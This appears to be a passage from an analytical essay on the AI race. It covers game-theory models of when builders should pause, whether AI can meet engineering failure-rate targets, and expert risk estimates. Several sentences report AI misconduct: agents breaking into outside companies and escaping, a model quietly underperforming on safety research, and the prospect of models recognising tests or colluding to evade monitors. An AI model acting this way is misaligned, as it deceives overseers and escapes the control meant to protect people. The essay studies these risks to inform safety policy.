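Suppose the winner takes all, so that a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C. If the rival pauses, racing raises the chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 12.3, so the state should pause if C is more than about 1.6. If the rival races, pausing lowers the chance of a safe win by about 24 points and the chance of catastrophe by less than three, so the state should pause only if C is more than about 8.9.

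Between 1.6 and 8.9 the game is a stag hunt. Below that range both states race, and above it both pause whatever the other does. In general, for equal rivals and a winner who takes all, the thresholds are

- to pause if the rival pauses: C > (1 − exp(−b))/(2(1 − s)) − 1
- to pause if the rival races: C > s(exp(b) − 1)/(2(1 − s)) − 1

A state that races against an equal rival that pauses has odds of exp(b) to 1 of winning, where exp(b) is 2.718 raised to the power b. Roussel and colleagues set b equal to (1 − s)/σ, where s is the chance that a racing state's system is safe and σ is technological uncertainty. In the table, s is 0.85 and σ is 0.1, so b is 1.5 and the odds are about 4.5 to 1.

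When σ is 0.2, the odds fall to about 2.1 to 1, and a state that pauses alone wins 32 per cent of the time. Pausing alongside a rival then makes sense once C passes about 0.8, and pausing alone once it passes about 2.2. The more luck matters, the less a state gains by hurrying. A smaller prize also makes pausing more attractive. If σ is 0.1 but the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, the threshold is 0.8 for pausing alongside a rival and 5.9 for pausing alone.

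(The figure of 8.9 looks like the "nine times as bad" in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, but the scales are different. Roussel and colleagues measure from a safe loss, whereas the post measures from a world in which nobody builds. On the post's scale, 8.9 would be almost 19.)

In this model, a state can sensibly hold back alone because it can still win, and when it does, its safe system replaces a rival's dangerous one, which prevents some catastrophes. In the post, a side that holds back can't win, so its restraint leaves the danger unchanged. Roussel and colleagues call their cautious option a moratorium, but it works more like slow and careful development. A state that closed its laboratories for good would have no chance of winning, and the risk from a racing rival would stay at 15 per cent.

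Careful development is most attractive to a state that is ahead. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the leader would win 90 per cent of the time if both states raced or both paused. If the leader pauses alone, it still wins 67 per cent of the time. It should pause alone once a catastrophe is about as bad as a safe win is good. The state that is behind has more to gain by hurrying, and it should keep racing against a leader that has paused until C reaches about 3.7.

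Roussel and colleagues' formula for b has the strange consequence that a racing state is faster the more risk it takes. The next table varies the risk of racing, keeps σ at 0.1, and again assumes equal rivals.

| Risk of catastrophe if the winner raced | C needed to pause alongside a rival | C needed to pause alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21 |
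| 50% | 0 | 73 |

As racing gets more dangerous, pausing together becomes easier to justify, but pausing alone becomes much harder. A rival that accepts a 50 per cent risk has 148 to 1 odds of beating an equally capable state that pauses, so the careful state almost never gets the chance to prevent a disaster. If the odds stayed at 4.5 to 1 however reckless the rival was, the last figure in the table would be 0.7 instead of 73.

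The truth is probably between these two assumptions. A laboratory can save months by skipping tests, but after that it has no more tests to skip. A laboratory whose systems keep failing may also have to stop and repair them, as OpenAI did when it paused training in July 2026. If recklessness adds less speed than Roussel and colleagues assume, a careful builder has a stronger case for holding back alone when the danger is very high.

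### Keeping a truce

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American think tank RAND, examines when two countries would cooperate. Each chooses whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate, which is less safe. The country that develops AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. A country going at the normal pace has a chance x, less than a half, of beating one that accelerates.

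A country that accelerates while its rival doesn't raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. On average, it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and in a stag hunt, where a truce can hold, if it is smaller. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the gain is 24, so a truce can hold if c is above 24.

If the rival accelerates, though, the country suffers c whatever it does, so holding back loses 24 without reducing c. Unlike in Roussel and colleagues' model, both countries suffer c even if the careful one wins. Abraham and colleagues admit that the danger might be greater if both accelerate than if only one does, and that this would change the game. If a second country accelerating added 30 to c, a country that held back while its rival accelerated would avoid that 30 and lose only 24.

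In the airliner case and all the AI races, a builder should hold back alone if this reduces its expected loss from a disaster by more than it reduces its expected prize. Holding back removes the whole danger when the hazard is private. When the hazard is shared, it removes only the danger the builder would have added, which may be very little if a rival is determined to go ahead.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for many rounds, with AGI arriving in any one of them. Until it does, the countries earn money from ordinary AI. Let k be the chance that a round passes without AGI. Let R be what each country earns in such a round if both go at the normal pace, and F what a country earns if it alone accelerates. Then both countries can commit to the normal pace if

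((1 − k)/k) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < R − F

Suppose c is only 10, too low for a truce in the single-round game. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, a truce can still hold, provided careful development earns at least 1.6 more per round than hasty development. The commercial argument for safety could help here, because customers who pay more for reliable AI would make a truce more profitable. But if the chance is 50 per cent, careful development has to earn 14 more per round, so a truce based on everyday profits gets weaker as AGI gets closer.

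Countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other side does. The threat works only if they can detect cheating, and nobody can carry it out once AGI has arrived. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasize inspections. Tan agrees that inspections calm a race while AGI is far away, but warns that they could set off a rush at the end. A country that learns its rival is about to finish might release an unsafe system of its own to avoid being second.

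In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repeated play. Root starts with a game in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, and finds that repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, as do powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

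In most of these models, the builder takes its rival's choice as given. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead consider a company that can bind itself in advance to spend more on safety. They find that its competitors should respond by slowing down too, which can leave all of them better off. Even a selfish company could then have a reason to move first towards safety while everyone else is racing. However, the company would have to be unable to drop the commitment quietly, and the commitment would achieve nothing against a rival that would race regardless.

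### Mistakes and rivalries at home

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, which makes a truce look easier than it may be. Suppose losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the true risk is 15 per cent. Both countries would then do best to stop. But if one believes the risk is 5 per cent, it will build regardless of what the other does, and in the simple model the other should then build as well.

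Accidents might correct such mistakes. Abraham and colleagues suggest that minor accidents could cause a public backlash that slows everyone down and makes coming first less valuable. Tan expects even serious accidents to have little effect as long as the winner still takes everything. Neither idea is part of the mathematics. Which is right probably depends on whether an accident changes people's estimate of the danger or only reminds them of a risk they had already accepted.

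In most of the models, the race also ends when one builder finishes. In reality the loser might carry on and build a dangerous system of its own, which Carlsmith argues would strengthen the case for staying out. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter, because each state leaves some of the safety work to the other. This doesn't contradict Carlsmith's argument, because it concerns how careful builders will be once they have decided to take part, not whether they should.

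Governments and companies can also have interests that differ from their country's. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American government has to win elections every four years, and may choose policies that help it do so even if they harm the country in the long run. Companies compete with each other, and Grace argues that this contest matters far more to them than to the public. Each company could find that V far exceeds H in the airliner formula, and keep racing after its government had concluded that the country would be better off waiting.

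## Whether AI can be engineered to a stated failure rate

Every formula for deciding when to hold back requires a value for p, the chance that the system fails. If AI developers could estimate p before release, as aircraft makers can for a new wing, they could set a limit in advance and stop whenever p exceeded it, whatever their rivals were doing. So far nobody can reliably estimate the chance that an advanced AI system will escape control, and more testing alone wouldn't make that possible.

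### How engineers set a target and meet it

Engineers begin with a specification, which states what the product must do and under what conditions. A bridge, for example, must carry a certain weight of traffic in a certain wind. The designers use a theory of the materials to predict how strong each girder will be, and they add a margin because steel, traffic and workmanship all vary. They test samples and compare the measurements with the predictions, so a test can expose a mistake in the theory even if nothing breaks. Engineers who had no part in the design check the result.

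Under the American code for highway bridges, a designer usually multiplies the expected weight of traffic by 1.75. Engineers chose such factors to give a reliability index of about 3.5. The index is the gap between a part's average strength and the average of the heaviest load it will face, divided by the uncertainty (one standard deviation) in that gap. If strength averages 100, load averages 65 and the uncertainty is 10, the index is 3.5. If the gap follows a bell curve, the chance that the load will exceed the part's strength at some point in the bridge's 75-year design life is about 1 in 4,300. The bridge may survive even then, because other parts can take up the load.

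The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for reactors is one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of operation, or about one a century for a fleet of 100 reactors. Engineers can't test this directly, so they list the sequences of events that could leave the fuel without cooling, such as a broken pipe followed by a pump that doesn't start. They then estimate the accident rate by combining the failure rates of the pipes and pumps, which they know from long experience.

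Airliners have the strictest target of the three. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives it as less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight. If a critical system only just met that target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

But that figure excludes software faults. Software doesn't wear out, so it fails only because of design mistakes, which may show up only in an unusual combination of circumstances. Safety margins don't help much. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, whereas a program that handles the inputs 8 and 10 correctly can still fail on 9.

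### What clean tests can show

An engineer who has no theory of how a system works can still test it many times without looking inside. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is roughly exp(−pn). This falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. After n trials without a failure, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

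Showing that a failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes three billion. A single failure raises the upper bound on the rate to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so the engineer needs nearly 60 per cent more trials to show the same rate.

Makers of protective equipment, such as a system that shuts down a chemical plant in an emergency, build it to one of four safety integrity levels. The table lists the failure rate that each level permits, as given in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), and adds the number of trials without a failure needed to show that equipment has reached that level.

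| Level | Permitted chance of failure when needed | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

A manufacturer with enough time could manage all of these. Equipment that works continuously has to meet hourly targets instead, and demonstrating the strictest would take 300 million hours without a failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard behind these levels highly recommends statistical testing for the top level while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

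In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see a failure in a flight computer with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for a thousand hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another thousand. They could claim a million hours on that evidence only if they already believed the program was that reliable before the test.

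Repairing faults as they turn up doesn't solve the problem. The common faults appear first, so each later one takes longer to find, and removing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which is a serious worry for AI. Retraining a model to remove one unwanted behaviour changes many of its weights, so the earlier failure-free trials were, strictly speaking, trials of a different system.

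A developer might point to its record instead. If a method has worked n times out of n, and nobody knows anything else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will work next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A laboratory that had released ten models without a catastrophe could claim an 11/12 chance of avoiding one with the next release, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance of failure. Even this estimate assumes that the next model resembles the previous ten, and developers usually advertise new models as different from earlier ones.

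AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Popular chatbots answer billions of prompts a day, so three billion trials of a short task may now be feasible, but somebody has to judge the answers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument after 20 years and accepted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment is reliable, including whatever decides if an output is correct. If an automatic grader catches only half of the failures, 30,000 trials with no detected failures show a failure rate below one in 5,000, not one in 10,000.

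Long tasks are harder still. An agent that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake, unless it catches its own errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by a Princeton group that includes Narayanan and Kapoor, proposed measuring several things that an average success rate hides, including whether an agent gives the same result each time, whether it copes with small changes to a task, and how much harm it does when it fails. The group found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, but a buyer of an agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time would still want to know whether it fails by making typing errors or by deleting databases.

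### When the tests differ from use

The 3/n rule also assumes that a system is as likely to fail in use as in tests, which is true only if the test cases are a fair sample of what the system will meet. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody could predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. AI researchers call a difference between the two environments distribution shift.

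In tests for loss of control, some distribution shift between testing and deployment is unavoidable. A builder willing to accept a 10 per cent risk would need only about 30 trials without a failure to show that its system was within the limit. But each trial would have to give the system a real opportunity to seize power, and a single failure could end the experiment and kill the people running it. A sealed laboratory removes that opportunity, so a trial there mainly shows how the system behaves when it is contained.

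A failure rate is even harder to measure when the system can tell a test from real use. Volkswagen's engineers programmed some of its diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would never have exposed this. Researchers found it by measuring the exhaust while they drove. An AI model that has learned to recognise tests could do the same. Suppose it recognises 999 in every 1,000 tests and behaves well in all of those. Then only about 30 of 30,000 clean trials are evidence of how it behaves in use, and 30 clean trials show only that the failure rate is below 10 per cent.

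Tests of ability can have the same problem. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing that it had done so.

### Whether anyone can write the specification

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has long argued that AI developers should follow the practices of other engineers. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that people worried about extinction were making a very dumb mistake by rejecting the safety practices of other fields. In 2022 he called for a written specification for AI, which he pictured as hundreds of pages setting out how a system should behave in each area of use and how much error was acceptable.

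Steven Byrnes replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes is a safety researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm, where his colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a device on the Parker Solar Probe that had to work inside the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what the device had to measure, how often, and how much error was acceptable. It worked when it reached the sun, even though they couldn't test it there beforehand. They could test it for heat, radiation and vibration, and compare the measurements with detailed models of how it worked.

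Byrnes then asks what the specification would be for an AI that does what Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because nobody had thought of one. An AI that could invent such a business would be worth a fortune because its owners couldn't say in advance what it should do. It would also make too many decisions, too quickly, for people to check.

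Byrnes still thinks engineering standards are the bare minimum for anything that has to work the first time in a new situation, and he doubts that any AI company has the skill, culture or time to meet them. If he is right, Achiam's comparison gives OpenAI a reason to stop building until it can meet the standards Achiam admires.

One reader of the post commented that AI companies already write very long specifications for their models, covering everything from medical advice to requests for bioweapons, and another thought these work fairly well on current systems. Byrnes considers them a waste of time for the autonomous systems he has in mind. He argues that adding rules won't stop a clever system from finding loopholes if it obeys only the letter of them, and that a system that obeys their spirit needs only one rule, not to do bad things.

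Testers can count how often a model explains how to make a nerve agent or deletes files without permission, though they can't count breaches of an instruction as vague as "be good". A detailed specification therefore lets them measure a failure rate for the behaviors it covers, even if it omits much of what matters about an inventive system.

Because AI improves gradually, developers might also learn from testing each model before building the next, but those tests may not show that the next model is safe. Byrnes compares the developers to someone who fears that an atomic bomb will ignite the atmosphere and so tests a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one two tenths as powerful. Each success shows only that the bomb tested was safe. The comparison fits a danger that appears all at once. AI misbehaviour has so far given some warning, as when OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies in July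 2026, but nobody knows whether a system capable of taking over would give any.

### Specifying only what must not happen

One of Byrnes's readers suggested using Nancy Leveson's methods, in which engineers list the losses they can't accept, work out which states of the system could lead to them, and design controls that keep the system out of those states. Engineers don't have to describe everything the system should do. In the reader's example, the designers of a device that lightning must not strike can ignore most of what it does, as long as they never let it be outside in a thunderstorm.

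For an AI agent, one unacceptable loss would be an attack on somebody else's computers. The state to avoid might be the agent having both hacking tools and an open internet connection. A developer can prevent that state without knowing what the agent is trying to invent.

Byrnes had anticipated a version of this reply, and says that nobody knows how to engineer even "don't break the law" to the standards of his old firm. This is convincing for rules that call for judgement, such as a ban on fraud, but less so for physical limits. Another reader proposed a switch that cuts the power to a data centre. Unlike the AI it controls, a switch is simple enough for ordinary reliability engineering. Nuclear reactors have protection systems for the same reason, and Littlewood and Strigini note that one could in principle be a few lines of code.

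An engineer could then set a failure target for the switch. Littlewood and Strigini say that the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor needed a failure probability no worse than one in 10 million each time it had to act. But a reactor's protection system responds to temperatures and pressures that engineers understand. The people guarding an AI would have to recognise that something was wrong before the system had copied itself elsewhere or talked them out of using the switch. Nobody could therefore work out the chance of losing control from the switch's failure rate alone, even if the switch were almost perfect.

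### Building reliable systems from unreliable parts

Another of Byrnes's readers suggests accepting that some AIs will go wrong and relying on the others to catch them. The reader argues that if 99.9 per cent of the AIs in a data centre are aligned, the task is like building a trustworthy institution out of people who aren't all trustworthy.

Engineers have built hardware to stated failure rates for decades. For example, three computers can make the same calculation and vote, so the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. If each computer fails once in 1,000 decisions, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail at once about three times in a million decisions.

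But if the three computers always failed together, the vote would go wrong once in 1,000 decisions, and the two extra computers would add no reliability. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately can still make mistakes on the same ones. Having several versions did improve reliability in such experiments, but by much less than the simple calculation suggests.

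Copies of one AI model have far more in common than those programs did, because they share the same training and weights. A shared fault can cause widespread failure, as it did in America's long-distance telephone network. The network's switches reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes out of service a year until 15 January 1990, when a fault in their shared software disrupted the network for nine hours. Misaligned AIs, unlike faulty switches, might also deliberately help one another.

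A developer could use monitors that another company had trained differently. This would probably help, but it would be hard to say how much. In an example from Butler and Finelli, engineers could test three versions for a century, see no two fail together, and conclude that the versions were independent. They could still be underestimating the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

### Proofs about software, and about models

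A mathematical proof avoids the 3/n limit because it covers every possible input. Until recently, proofs about real software required too much work for most projects. Verifying one small operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found.

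Developers often test a software library with programs that feed it huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 of these test programs can't crash or misuse memory on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a particular kind of chip running Linux. This is an advance on 1993, when Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but said that no problem yet qualified.

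They also warned that a proof holds only as far as its description fits reality, which is still true. As in Russell's air traffic example, the description may leave something out. A library that opens photographs could never crash and still return the wrong photograph every time. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that now that AI makes proofs easy to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells this kind of verification, but their point agrees with Byrnes's.

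For AI safety, proofs are most immediately useful for the ordinary software around a model, such as the closed environments that hold agents during tests and the programs that decide which files an agent may open. A builder could prove that some of this software has no flaws of a particular kind, which would close off some of the ways an agent could escape. The builder could do this without waiting for its rivals, and its customers would benefit too.

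Proving something about the model itself is much harder, because nobody can yet define mathematically what it means for an AI to deceive or seek power. An engineer would want a theory that explained a model's behaviour in terms of its parts, as thoroughly as metallurgy explains a girder's. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years working towards one. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team, after finding a complete account of a model's mechanisms difficult to achieve, had turned to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had also moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

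Lindsey says the change is urgent because developers have been able to watch for trouble by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but newer models do more of their reasoning internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team is therefore building monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Anthropic already uses some, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

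Such a monitor can be well worth having, and developers can measure how often it catches misbehaviour that they have planted. But they can't use it to calculate how a model will behave in a situation that nobody has tried, whereas the Parker Solar Probe's engineers could make that kind of calculation for their device.

### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Engineers in many industries present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. A safety case must state precisely what it covers because, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains, no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

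Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that AI companies have adopted the term "safety case" but dropped most of its meaning. They say that in a democracy the public and its representatives should decide how much risk to accept. Engineers can then turn that decision into a threshold and show whether a system meets it. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, helped establish this approach during the Cold War. He proposed that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of everyday risks, and that designers should aim for a risk at least a thousand times lower.

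AI companies have promised that their models won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" or deliberately undermine safety measures. They haven't said what counts as a catastrophe or how small the chance of one has to be. Khlaaf and Myers West think fear of losing a race with China has helped companies get away with far weaker thresholds than other dangerous technologies have to meet. They also object to using average human performance as the standard, because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do.

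They are right about the missing numbers. But in April 2025 they also treated the idea of AI systems acting against their developers as speculation, a view that is hard to maintain now that OpenAI's agents escaped the following year. Their preferred methods work best when a system has a fixed job, such as identifying military targets. It is much less clear how to write a safety case for an agent that might leave the setting the case describes.

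The older industries are also less strict about software than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. Littlewood and Strigini's rough summary of aviation's software standard, as they saw it around 1990, is that the failure rate must be extremely low, nobody can prove that it is, and so another, insufficient method has to do. Airliners have still turned out to be very safe, but airlines know this from the many hours they have flown. If a new airliner falls short, regulators can ground it after one or two crashes.

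A builder of superintelligence might not get a second attempt. Littlewood and Strigini say that when nobody can show that a system meets its safety requirement, people can decide not to use it, use it with limited confidence, or set a weaker requirement, at least at first, as an open political decision about how much risk to accept. A company that makes this decision alone, with a rival close behind, will be tempted to set the requirement at whatever its latest model can pass.

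## What disputed risk estimates do to the incentive to hold back

A company that sets its own limit on risk still needs an estimate of the risk to compare with that limit. Nobody can yet measure the chance of losing control of an advanced AI system, so builders have to rely on opinion. In the simplest game-theory model of the AI race, if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a builder whose rival is holding back should hold back too if it thinks the risk is above 10 per cent. AI researchers are almost evenly split on whether the risk is that high.

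### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. About 15 per cent of those contacted, or 2,778 researchers, replied. Nearly all respondents answered a question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each then got one of three questions about extinction. The averages below come from an earlier version of the paper by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

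| What respondents gave a probability for | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances causing human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 10% | 19% | 51% |

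The estimate in the last row was higher than the one in the second, as it had been in 2022, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and should therefore be less likely. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a specific cause seems to have made disaster sound more likely. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the question included examples of very unlikely events.

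Even from the responses to one question, a builder can reach two different conclusions, depending on whether it uses the median or the mean. The median for the second row is 5 per cent, which is below the 10 per cent threshold. A minority of respondents gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16 per cent, above the threshold.

Estimates also vary with who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave an average of about 50 per cent on a similar question. In a group that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes as roughly junior AI professionals, three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 per cent. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), estimates range from effectively zero, given by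 Yann LeCun, to 99 per cent, given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. That survey also found that many AI experts knew little about basic AI safety ideas, which is a reason to give their estimates less weight. But the people who do know those ideas have often studied them because they were already worried.

### What forecasters expect

Some researchers have asked superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, to estimate the risk. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent.

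The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer estimates, from May and June 2026, of the chance that by 2100 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert estimate was 2 per cent if AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, and 10 per cent if it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by then. Two experts could therefore agree on how dangerous each kind of AI is and still give very different overall estimates because they disagree about how fast AI will advance.

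In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts answered in three rounds and could change their ratings after reading one another's reasons. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions. They put the chance at 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and the ability to design weapons.

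These experts were asked about much smaller catastrophes than the forecasters were, so their far higher estimates don't necessarily mean they are more alarmed. For Saeri and colleagues, a catastrophe could be a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, it meant about 800 million deaths. When the institute asked about an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, the median expert put the chance by 2050 at 62 per cent. A builder could survive many catastrophes of that size, so the higher estimates are weak evidence of whether it has a selfish reason to stop.

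### What people inside the laboratories say

Several AI company leaders have given figures above the researchers' median. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. Sam Altman has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

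Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he saw a more than 10 per cent chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). He wrote this after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned from the company in protest. The figure was a personal estimate, and Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, notes that he considered the current risks low. A Chinese news brief, TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, adds that he was worried about superintelligence produced by self-improving AI and said Anthropic had not found a way to align it.

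Hubinger's figure is at least twice the 2026 expert panel's median estimate for a much smaller disaster by 2050, even assuming rapid progress. He knows more than most of those experts about what the laboratories are building, but that doesn't make him a better forecaster. Insiders could have reasons to exaggerate the danger, since fear makes their products sound powerful, and reasons to play it down, since their jobs depend on the work. But it is hard to see how a company's sales benefit when a senior employee says that its work might kill everyone and that it doesn't know how to prevent this.

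### Why these numbers are not failure rates

Airlines can eventually check an airliner maker's claim that a part fails once in a million flights. But Hubinger's 10 per cent describes how strongly he believes something about a single future. Saeri and colleagues say that their own results also summarise expert belief, not real-world frequencies.

Forecasters can still show that such beliefs deserve trust by making many predictions and checking whether events they call 10 per cent likely happen about a tenth of the time. Nobody has such a record for human-level AI, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, and nobody can build one for human extinction.

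To decide whether to stop, a builder also needs to know how much its own choice would change the risk, which none of these surveys measured. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent may be assuming that developers will slow down, or that governments will step in after the first serious accident. Some of the forecasters in the 2026 panel gave lower figures for this reason. If a builder then treats the 5 per cent as a reason to continue, it removes one of the precautions that made the estimate low.

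### The most optimistic builder decides

Disagreement about the danger matters more when each builder can go ahead alone than when they must decide together, because the decision then falls to whichever has the lowest estimate. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that whoever acts is likely to be the one who made the most optimistic honest error, so the group acts more often than it should.

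Suppose five builders could each release a system whose risk is unacceptable, and each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging it acceptable. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. The chance that at least one proceeds is about 67 per cent.

One builder can do little about this alone. Even if it improved its methods until it never made the mistake, the other four would still have a 59 per cent chance of producing a release. To bring the overall chance down to 20 per cent, each of the five would have to cut its chance of error to about 4 per cent.

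Builders read the same research and use similar tests, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. In the next table, each builder's chance of error is still 20 per cent.

| How the five builders judge | At least one proceeds | All five proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 67% | 0.03% |
| Half the time with one shared judgement, otherwise independently | 44% | 10% |
| Always with one shared judgement | 20% | 20% |

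When builders rely on the same evidence, a release is less likely, but if that evidence is misleading, none of them will object. A shared blind spot can also make every builder more likely to be wrong. If all five trusted a test that the system had learned to recognise, each might have a 70 per cent chance of error. Because they would err together, the chance of a release would also be 70 per cent, slightly higher than with five independent judgements.

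The builders would do much better if they judged separately and then accepted a majority vote. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance of being wrong, at least three of the five would be wrong only about 6 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a similar "principle of conformity", under which a person who could act alone should give weight to the fact that others in the same position have chosen not to.

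*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the problem to an auction, in which the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that finds that it alone is willing to release a system should doubt its own risk estimate.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that people acting without general consent have done a great deal of good, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. This is a fair warning against applying the principle to every new idea. But a scientist who publishes an unpopular theory can be wrong without doing much damage, and the case for deferring to others is far stronger when a mistake can't be undone.

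AI companies also have a reason, not included in the model, to ignore the principle. A builder that defers to the others gives up the prize if one of them later changes its mind and builds.

### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

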